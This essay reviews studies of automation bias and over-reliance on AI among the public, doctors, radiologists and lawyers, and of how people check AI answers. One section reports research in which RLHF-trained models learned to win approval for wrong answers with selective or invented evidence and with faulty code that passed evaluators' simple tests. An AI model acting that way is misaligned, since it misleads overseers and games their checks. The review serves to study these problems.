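| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know": without AI | "I don't know": with AI | Right answers: without AI | Right answers: with AI |
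|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI, the share of right answers fell by more than half when no money was at stake. Many people must therefore have given up an answer that they would otherwise have got right, because the share would have stayed the same if the AI had only replaced blanks with wrong answers. People with AI also felt much surer of their answers. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

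Financial stakes led people to use the AI less and answer more questions correctly. People asked for the AI's answer on 4.9 of six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. But the stakes did little to restore people's willingness to say "I don't know". They had no clear effect in Study 2, and in Study 3 they raised the share of "I don't know" answers by six percentage points for people with AI and nine for people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to decline to answer, but none of the three experiments supported this.

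Under this payment rule, answering makes sense only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, people with AI and money at stake answered 16% of the questions correctly and about 76% incorrectly, losing an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent per question. The stakes were small, since nobody could lose more than 60 cents in total, although the basic fee for taking part was only 30 pence. A larger sum might have made people more careful.

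Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain these results, because the AI was nearly always wrong. That doesn't quite follow, because the participants had no way of knowing this. Whether it was sensible to rely on the AI depends on what they had reason to believe, and someone whose own chatbot usually answers such questions correctly could reasonably expect the same of this one. When no money was at stake, a wrong answer was no worse than a blank, so even a weak hint was worth using. The same incentive leads models to guess on tests that don't penalise wrong answers.

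People consulted the AI less when mistakes could lose them money, which suggests that some of them had doubts all along but didn't act on them when mistakes had no penalty. If they had fully believed the AI, the prospect of losing money would have been a reason to consult it more. Their high confidence is harder to defend than their answers. It can be reasonable to write down a chatbot's guess about a film one barely remembers, but a confidence of 76 out of 100 needs better grounds.

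### When the right answer doesn't get through

People can also do badly with a model that is capable of giving the right answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Andrew Bean and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford, tested whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. The 1,298 participants read short descriptions of a person with symptoms, then had to name conditions that might explain them and decide what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they liked.

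When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Over-reliance can explain only part of this gap. If people had given the model the full description and copied its answer, they would have named a relevant condition nearly every time. Instead, some left out important symptoms, and others received several suggestions and did not pick the right one. More suspicion of the model would not have fixed either problem. Leaving out symptoms left the model without information it needed, and passing over a correct suggestion is under-reliance, the opposite of what happened in the film experiments.

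The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it in more detail or in less. Still, the trial matters for premise 3, because a user can't assess a diagnosis properly if she doesn't realise that she never told the model about her stiff neck.

### What people do while they work

We can tell little from a final answer about how someone reached it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people (average age 22) as they worked with a model based on GPT-4. They ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the model's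 output, including 11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice. For those two tasks, they measured over-reliance by the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's final text. For the ranking task, they compared each person's performance with and without the model.

A program then grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers looked for groups with especially high or low over-reliance. In the travel task, people who over-relied heavily copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit the text. People with low over-reliance pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text afterwards. In the ranking task, people who over-relied heavily went back to the model's answer for each item, while others read it once and ranked the items themselves.

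Copying is linked to over-reliance partly because of how over-reliance is measured, since anyone who pastes a paragraph containing three errors without editing it has kept three errors. People's behavior before they had an answer to copy is more informative. In the travel task, and in some analyses of the summary task, people with low over-reliance spent time at the start reading the instructions or the article. Several said they had formed a rough idea of what they wanted before they used the model, which gave them something to compare its answer with. But careful people may both read instructions and catch errors, so Liu and colleagues can't show that reading first would help everyone else.

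A group of only nine participants in the ranking task paused for a long time, typed a follow-up question to the model, and then accepted its wrong answer, even though they had a search engine on the same screen. The researchers had instructed the model to defend its errors with plausible reasons, so asking it again could only make things worse. Ordinary models also sometimes abandon a right answer when a user challenges it. Simple advice to "question the AI" would not fix these participants' behavior, because asking the same model again does not verify its answer.

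This was still a laboratory task. The researchers told participants to use the model, gave them 15 minutes per task and warned that they might pay less to anyone who didn't take part seriously. The best evidence on behaviour outside the laboratory comes from Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. A model classified whether the user showed each of 11 behaviours at least once in the conversation.

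Users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% and pointed out that it might be missing context in 20.3%. Far more often, in 85.7% of the conversations, they refined or built on an earlier reply. These conversations were 5.6 times as likely as the others to include a challenge to Claude's reasoning, though some of that difference may arise because a longer conversation offers more chances to object.

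These percentages don't measure how often people check answers. The logs contain only what people typed, so someone who looked up a claim in a library catalogue would count as not having checked it. Many conversations also contain nothing that needs checking, such as a request for a birthday rhyme. Anthropic also left out conversations in which a person asks one question, reads the answer and leaves. The percentages may also overcount checking, because a user who only asked Claude whether it was sure might count as having questioned its reasoning.

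Comparisons within the data avoid some of these problems. About one conversation in eight produced output such as a document, code or an app. In those conversations, users gave more detailed instructions but checked facts less often (5.5%, compared with 9.2% in other conversations). They also questioned the reasoning less and were less likely to notice missing context. Output that looks finished may discourage doubts, but checks made outside the conversation, such as running code to see if it works, could explain at least some of the gap.

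## Automation bias among professionals

Few people in the film and puzzle experiments knew enough to contradict the chatbot with confidence. Professionals often know enough, and a hospital relies on this when it asks a radiologist to approve an AI's reading of a scan. If expertise protects people from automation bias, premise 2 could be true of the public but false of the people whose mistakes with AI do the most damage. Most experiments on this question come from medicine.

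### Wrong suggestions on breast scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem reliable. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

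When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%.

On these percentages, the very experienced group rated about 71% of the 40 scans correctly, and the inexperienced group about 62%. Someone who copied every suggestion without looking at the scans would have scored 70%. The students with gauges in Skitka's study also did barely better than if they had followed every suggestion, but they did not have years of training.

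As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the readings. The experiment also compares scans with correct suggestions to scans with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 scans the radiologists would have rated correctly without any suggestion.

In a 2026 eye-tracking study, ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The eye-tracking suggests how these omission errors happen. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers spent less time looking at cancers that the AI had not flagged. This fits Parasuraman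 and Manzey's view that people withdraw attention from whatever a machine seems to be handling. However, the study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose cases with many AI errors.

Another recent experiment found that training gave much stronger protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. For each case, about half of the residents saw an estimate that fitted the findings, and the others saw one that was 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. The residents then chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine follow-up.

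| Experiment and group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

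The advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were hardly affected. They also recognised which estimates to distrust. Their median confidence in the AI was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the early-stage residents.

The difference between the residents and the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's earlier study probably lies in the task rather than in their ability to resist AI. The residents read the findings in plain words, so an advanced resident could see that a description of a malignant lump didn't fit a low risk estimate. The radiologists had to find the contrary evidence in the image, and adjacent BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart. Expertise seems to protect people when it lets them see that the advice conflicts with the evidence, but much less when the evidence is hard to read.

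Automation bias partly reflects a general tendency to follow bad advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

These results do not mean that radiologists should work without AI. The same review describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76), which suggests that the radiologists were not overlooking many cancers that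 the AI missed.

### Knowing medicine and knowing about AI

A doctor may know a great deal about kidney disease but nothing about how a language model produces its answers. Training about AI is meant to fill that gap, and it takes much less time than gaining ten more years of clinical experience.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. The doctors did not have to look at the recommendations,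 and all of them could use their usual reference sources.

Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the doctors given flawed advice got the top diagnosis right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. The effect was probably larger on doctors who read the wrong advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

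So these doctors were still susceptible to automation bias after a 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group, so we don't know whether they would have done worse on the flawed cases without the course.

The trial also had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of right advice. That loss could be substantial. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial by the same research group, compared AI-trained doctors who had a model with others who did not. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, according to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026). If the cases in the 2025 trial were as hard for unaided doctors, wrong advice may have lowered scores only slightly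 compared with having no AI.

### Good advice that doctors reject

An expert confident enough to overrule a wrong suggestion may also overrule a right one. Many people saw this in a trial from late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half also had GPT-4. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, and the next tests to order. Graders who did not know which doctors had GPT-4 marked the answers.

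Doctors scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Senior doctors gained no more from it than doctors in training, and frequent chatbot users gained no clear advantage over those who rarely used chatbots, although these subgroups were too small to rule out a real difference.

Goh and colleagues did not count how often doctors saw a right suggestion and turned it down, so their results do not establish that the doctors ignored an adviser better than themselves. The doctors may have received worse answers than GPT-4 gave when it worked alone, as members of the public did in the Oxford trial, because they typed whatever they liked, while the researchers gave the model the full text of each case and a prompt refined over several rounds. The marking may also have favoured the model, since a missing item scored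 zero and a model can fill in every box in seconds, whereas the doctors spent about nine minutes on each case.

In a trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, diagnosed complex written cases. Those in the AI group first gave their own diagnoses, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 57.5% of the AI group's final answers, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

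In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected only 85 of these answers, or 48%. In another 69 cases, the first answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, and the doctors changed to a wrong answer only once. Unlike the people in the film quiz, who gave up right answers for wrong ones, these specialists mostly erred by keeping wrong answers after a right suggestion.

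The figure of one in 69 is less impressive than it looks. The 69 seem to be all the correct first answers in the AI group, including those that GPT-5 agreed with, so doctors saw a wrong suggestion in fewer than 69 cases. Even if they saw one in only half of them, the rate would still be only about 3%. But doctors could list three diagnoses, so a doctor with the right answer could keep it and add GPT-5's wrong one. They also had to commit to an answer before seeing the suggestion, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch's study saw theirs along with the scan.

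This design may also exaggerate how much the doctors improved. The AI group was right 25.4% of the time before seeing GPT-5's suggestions, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. The AI group may have put less effort into their first answers because they knew help was coming. Comparing the two groups' final answers avoids this problem and shows a gain of about 20 points.

*Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that a specialist might reject an AI's correct diagnosis because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A doctor who couldn't work out the answer may therefore not recognise it when she sees it. When an AI marks a spot on a scan, checking is easier because she can look at the spot. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, people are worst at judging AI help on the problems where they need it most.

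### How much agreement is over-reliance?

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI may have made the mistake on her own, as with the 10-cent ball. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often that happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients played by GPT-4o. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to carry out. In the others, it still produced diagnoses, but the doctor could not see them.

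Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the assistant's suggestions, compared with 62.3% when the suggestions were hidden. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Because doctors often made the same error without seeing the suggestion, the assistant can account for at most the 17-point difference, not the full 55.8%. Even that difference could be due to chance, because the study was small.

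The doctors could not use reference books or websites in either condition, so the benefit may be smaller in a real clinic. One of the three authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. But the researchers published their data and code, and the people who judged the diagnoses did not know which doctors had seen the assistant's suggestions.

The strongest case that AI advice does far more good than harm comes from a study of ear disease. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear doctors to diagnose 100 images without AI, and again three months later with an image classifier's suggestions. The classifier got the main diagnosis right on 95 of the 100 images. Across 1,300 pairs of readings, the doctors corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 right diagnoses to wrong ones.

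The AI can't be to blame for most of those 46 cases. In 33 of them, the classifier's output matched the doctor's correct first diagnosis, and the doctor changed the diagnosis anyway. People don't always give the same answer when they see the same picture three months later. In the other 13 cases, the classifier's output differed from a correct first diagnosis.

Doctors corrected 384 wrong diagnoses after seeing the classifier's suggestions and ended up with a wrong diagnosis in only 13 cases where they had first been right. That is an excellent overall result, but a poor measure of how well doctors resist wrong advice, because the classifier rarely gave any. The published counts imply that doctors whose first diagnosis was right received a wrong suggestion between 41 and 46 times, so the 13 errors amount to about 30% of those cases. When the classifier agreed with a right first diagnosis,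 doctors changed it only about 4% of the time. On this evidence, a wrong suggestion is still fairly likely to mislead an ear doctor, and the total harm was small because the classifier was rarely wrong.

The results by seniority show why more experienced doctors don't always benefit most.

| Group | Right without AI | Right with AI | Followed the AI when it contradicted their first answer | Right when they rejected it |
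|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% | 42.3% |
| Senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% | 46.7% |
| Junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% | 16.7% |

The professors were the best diagnosticians without AI, but the senior residents overtook them with it. The professors rejected the AI's advice about twice as often, and most of their diagnoses in those cases were wrong. No group did as well as the classifier alone. Only three professors took part, so their results may reflect individual habits. Every doctor worked without AI first and with it three months later, so some of the improvement may come from what they learned in between, especially among the residents.

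### Doctors with real patients

All these trials of reliance took place away from patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked whether specialists copied from a chatbot's reports in two busy hospitals in western China. The chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial included 111 specialists and 2,069 patients, and about two-thirds of the patients used the chatbot.

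Working quickly gave the specialists a reason to copy from the chatbot's reports. They spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, and their consultations lasted 3.1 minutes when the patient had used the chatbot alone, compared with 4.4 minutes when the patient had not used it. But a classifier did little better than chance at telling the two groups' clinical notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in the notes on diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not adopt the chatbot's text directly.

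It is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy the reports wholesale, since that should have left traces of the chatbot's style in their notes, but it is weaker evidence that they would have caught a mistake. In a later comparison, the chatbot's reports and the doctors' notes disagreed in fewer than 6% of cases, though in many others the doctor had written nothing to compare. So a doctor who thought for herself would usually have written much the same thing as one who simply followed the report. Nobody planted errors in the reports, for good ethical reasons, so the trial can't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong diagnosis.

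### Invented citations in court

Court filings also show how professionals work, and the errors in them are public. A lawyer can discover that a case doesn't exist by looking it up, which takes no rare expertise, so when an invented case reaches a judge, the most likely explanation is that nobody checked it.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer in Louisiana who used Claude to write a motion in a personal injury case. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr found seven quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. In May 2026, he fined the lawyer 1,000 dollars and sent him on a three-hour course, writing that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse".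 He also granted part of the motion.

This lawyer knew that the model had already invented quotations in this document. In Jovchevski and colleagues' terms, he showed weak automation bias, since he never opened the decisions he was citing. Like the nine people in the ranking task, he also made the mistake of asking the model about its own error. The clerk's check had worked, but it no longer helped once the lawyer replaced the draft the clerk had read.

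Specialised legal software reduces the risk but does not remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in research tools that retrieve real legal documents before they answer. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports that even the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell admitted to about three dozen errors in a filing in April 2026, though it described some as clerical.

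Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps the best-known count of court cases involving AI hallucinations. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported 712 entries in December 2025. By 10 October 2026 there were 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States (Vaquill, 2026).

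Many of these people were not professionals. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites an analysis in which people represented themselves in 60% of the American cases. If that share still held in October, about 600 of the American cases involved lawyers. Another database had recorded 284 Canadian decisions by early November. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that people represented themselves in 83% of the Canadian decisions examined.

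It is also unclear whether the number of cases is still rising. Legal Reader reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025, and describes the problem as accelerating. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be right if the number peaked early in the year. The fall might mean that lawyers check more or models produce fewer false citations, or only that judges have stopped remarking on every one.

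None of these counts gives a rate of over-reliance, because nobody knows how many invented citations lawyers saw and removed. Suppose that 1,000 filings with false citations reached a court. If models had put false citations into 100,000 drafts, the lawyers would have caught 99% of the bad drafts. If the number was only 2,000, they would have caught half, and a database of court decisions would look the same in both cases.

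The counts also leave out every false citation that nobody noticed. In the analysis that Legal Reader cites, 53% of the errors were cases that did not exist and 26% were misleading descriptions of real ones. A judge can detect an invented case by looking it up, but has to read a real case to discover that it has been misdescribed. The true share of misleading descriptions is therefore probably higher than 26%.

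Invented references in research papers pose the same problem. A reader may discover that a cited work does not exist, but a count of these cases would leave out the invented references that nobody checked and those that careful authors deleted before submission.

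## What it takes to catch an error, and whether AI use erodes it

Checking whether a cited court case exists takes a few minutes and no special knowledge, but many other errors are harder to catch. Premise 3 is that people with the right knowledge, method and time can still catch a useful share of these. Whether they can depends on the kind of error and how they look for it.

### Three ways to check an answer

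A reader can compare an answer with an outside source, compare it with what she already knows, or examine the answer itself, asking whether its parts agree and how anyone could have established them. Suppose a student asks a model about the Montgomery bus boycott and gets this answer, made up for the example:

> Police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks on 1 December 1956 for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. The city's Black residents then boycotted the buses for 381 days. "We cannot run a city on empty buses," Mayor W. A. Gayle admitted, and on 21 December 1956 the buses began running without segregation.

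The arrest took place in 1955, and the mayor's remark is invented. The answer also leaves out *Browder v. Gayle*, a lawsuit in which Black women challenged segregation on the buses. A federal court ruled in their favour in June 1956, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling that November. From this answer, the student will conclude that the boycott alone forced the city to give in.

The false date is the easiest fault to catch. A reader can find the right one in any encyclopaedia in less than a minute. A reader who knows nothing about the boycott could also notice that 381 days do not fit between 1 and 21 December 1956, though she would not know which figure was wrong. If the model had also moved the end of the boycott to 1957, the figures would have been consistent and she would have noticed nothing.

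The quotation is harder to check. Searching for the exact words is quick, but finding nothing proves little, because many real remarks survive only in newspapers that are not online. Reading the Montgomery papers could take days and would still leave some doubt. A historian of the period would be suspicious immediately, knowing that Gayle joined the segregationist Citizens' Council during the boycott and that the city fought the lawsuit all the way to the Supreme Court. A reader without that knowledge can still ask where the quotation comes from, which is part of what historians call source criticism. The answer includes no source, which is reason enough to leave the quotation out, even though the mayor could have said something like it.

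As with the summary of the drug trial, looking up each sentence won't reveal the omission. The student would have to read a full account, which might take half an hour, and recognise that the lawsuit matters. The historian would notice at once that it was missing, but it took her years to learn what she knows. A little knowledge may even do harm, since many people remember the boycott as the whole story and would find the answer they expected. Someone who knew nothing might do better by asking how a boycott could overturn a segregation law. But the invented quotation seems to explain this, which helps to hide the omission.

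An outside source helps only if it is reliable and independent of the AI's answer. A website that copied the answer would repeat every mistake in it, so professional fact-checkers look at what others say about a site before they trust it, a habit known as lateral reading.

### When checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. Solving a hard sudoku may take an hour, but anyone can check the completed grid in a couple of minutes. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, and software can check a mathematical proof if someone has written it in a formal language. Other tasks have no such shortcut. To be sure that a summary of a 300-page report leaves out nothing important, someone has to read the report, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save.

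In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer or working it out themselves against the ease of accepting it. They tested this with mazes. A simulated AI told participants which exit was correct, and was wrong on about a fifth of the test mazes. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze.

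On easy and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On hard mazes, it reduced over-reliance, presumably because following a coloured line takes far less effort than finding the way. Written directions for the same route ("left, left, up") did not help, since following them was hard work too. In a small follow-up, the line changed colour wherever it went through a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers.

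Before this study, experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and her co-authors suggest that those explanations took about as much effort to check as the task itself. That is plausible, but mazes are unusually easy to check, because a route to the wrong exit has to cross a wall somewhere. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses the term "error verifiability" for whether a justification lets a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Written arguments usually have much less of it than maze routes. An argument for a false claim about the boycott can read as smoothly as an argument for a true one, and checking it takes additional effort. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), on people who use models to label texts, makes the same point about written explanations.

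### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested how well prose explanations help people check facts. Eighty people, split into five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims. The claims were written to be as hard to judge as possible, and half were false. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia for each claim. A third saw ChatGPT's verdict on each claim, with a short explanation based on the same paragraphs. The verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

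| What people saw | Correct on all claims | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Claim and Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People with the explanations were as accurate as people with the paragraphs and took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with the explanations agreed with it 65% of the time. People who saw only the claims misjudged 51% of the same ones, so the explanations added about 14 errors per 100 of these claims.

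If people's accuracy in each column stayed the same, ChatGPT would have to be right about 70% of the time for its explanations to be as useful as the paragraphs. The model was GPT-3.5, and current models would presumably do much better than that on such claims. Their explanations would therefore make people more accurate on average, but people might be just as likely to accept the remaining mistakes.

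Of two other groups, one received arguments for both sides and the other received the paragraphs together with the explanation. Both groups were less likely to accept ChatGPT's errors, but neither was more accurate overall than the people who had only the paragraphs.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, supports the main finding. Participants checked details that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. People who saw three relevant passages worked faster than people who had the whole article, and were about as accurate. People who saw a model's explanation were also faster, but they missed more errors. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, which probably made its explanations more misleading than usual.

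The software chose the passages by looking for words that also appeared in the answer, so it would be unlikely to find a passage about something the answer left out, such as the Montgomery lawsuit. Irons and her co-authors mention an earlier experiment in which people who worked from extracts missed more key information than people who had the full text.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, which suggests that ordinary users can check outside sources and notice contradictions when the response contains them.

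Sometimes a user has no way to check the AI's answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. They concluded that only explanations arguing both for and against the AI's answer made participants better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

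Its own figures do not quite support this. People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and, as the published figures imply, about 53% of the wrong ones. With two-sided explanations, they accepted 68% and 47%. With the full text of the model's reasoning, they accepted 76% and 55%. The gap between right and wrong answers accepted was 21 points with either aid, so the reasoning text helped people tell them apart as much as the two-sided explanations did. Two-sided explanations might still be better where accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful, since people accepted fewer wrong answers with them. But each group had only 25 people, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

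### Training on human approval

Training on human ratings, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can reward an answer for merely looking right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes errors harder to catch. The researchers trained two small models to earn approval from programs that imitated human judges, then asked people to evaluate the models' answers to questions about long texts and their solutions to programming problems.

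After the training, which included no instruction to mislead anyone, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their wrong answers more often. The evaluators' comments suggest this happened because the models supported wrong answers about the texts with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' simple tests.

The evaluators had three minutes for each question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, which most people would need at least ten minutes to read properly. Other people, working without a time limit, had already established the right answers, so the errors could be found. On this evidence, approval training makes checking harder but not futile. Current models are much larger, and developers also train them on other signals, such as whether a program works, so it is unclear how far the result applies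 to them.

Later experiments tested whether AI can persuade people of false claims. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 were better at steering people towards wrong answers than humans who earned money for doing so. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth gave them no consistent advantage. However, a later correction reversed the false beliefs.

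These models were told to persuade, so the experiments don't replicate Wen's result. They do show that a reader shouldn't treat a convincing argument as a check on accuracy. The correction worked because it added information from outside the original conversation.

### Does using AI weaken the ability to check?

These experiments all measure how well people check at one moment. That ability could decline if people stop practising the work they are supposed to check. In the earlier travel agency example, staff corrected 60% of wrong visa answers, and their checks saved more than they cost. If years of relying on the model lowered that share below 40%, the checks would lose money, even if staff never rejected a right answer. Deskilling, the loss of unaided ability through regular use of an aid, could therefore undermine premise 3 in a workplace where it once held.

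The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that after a period of using AI, doctors did worse without it than they had before. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. If the doctors saw different patients or had busier days in the later period, their results could have fallen without any loss of skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) counts the study among the largely correlational evidence on deskilling. An advantage of the colonoscopy study is that it examined experienced doctors doing their ordinary work, which few of the experiments do.

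*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew press attention in 2026 for a similar result. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether four news headlines, each paired with an image, were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points when people used the chatbot.

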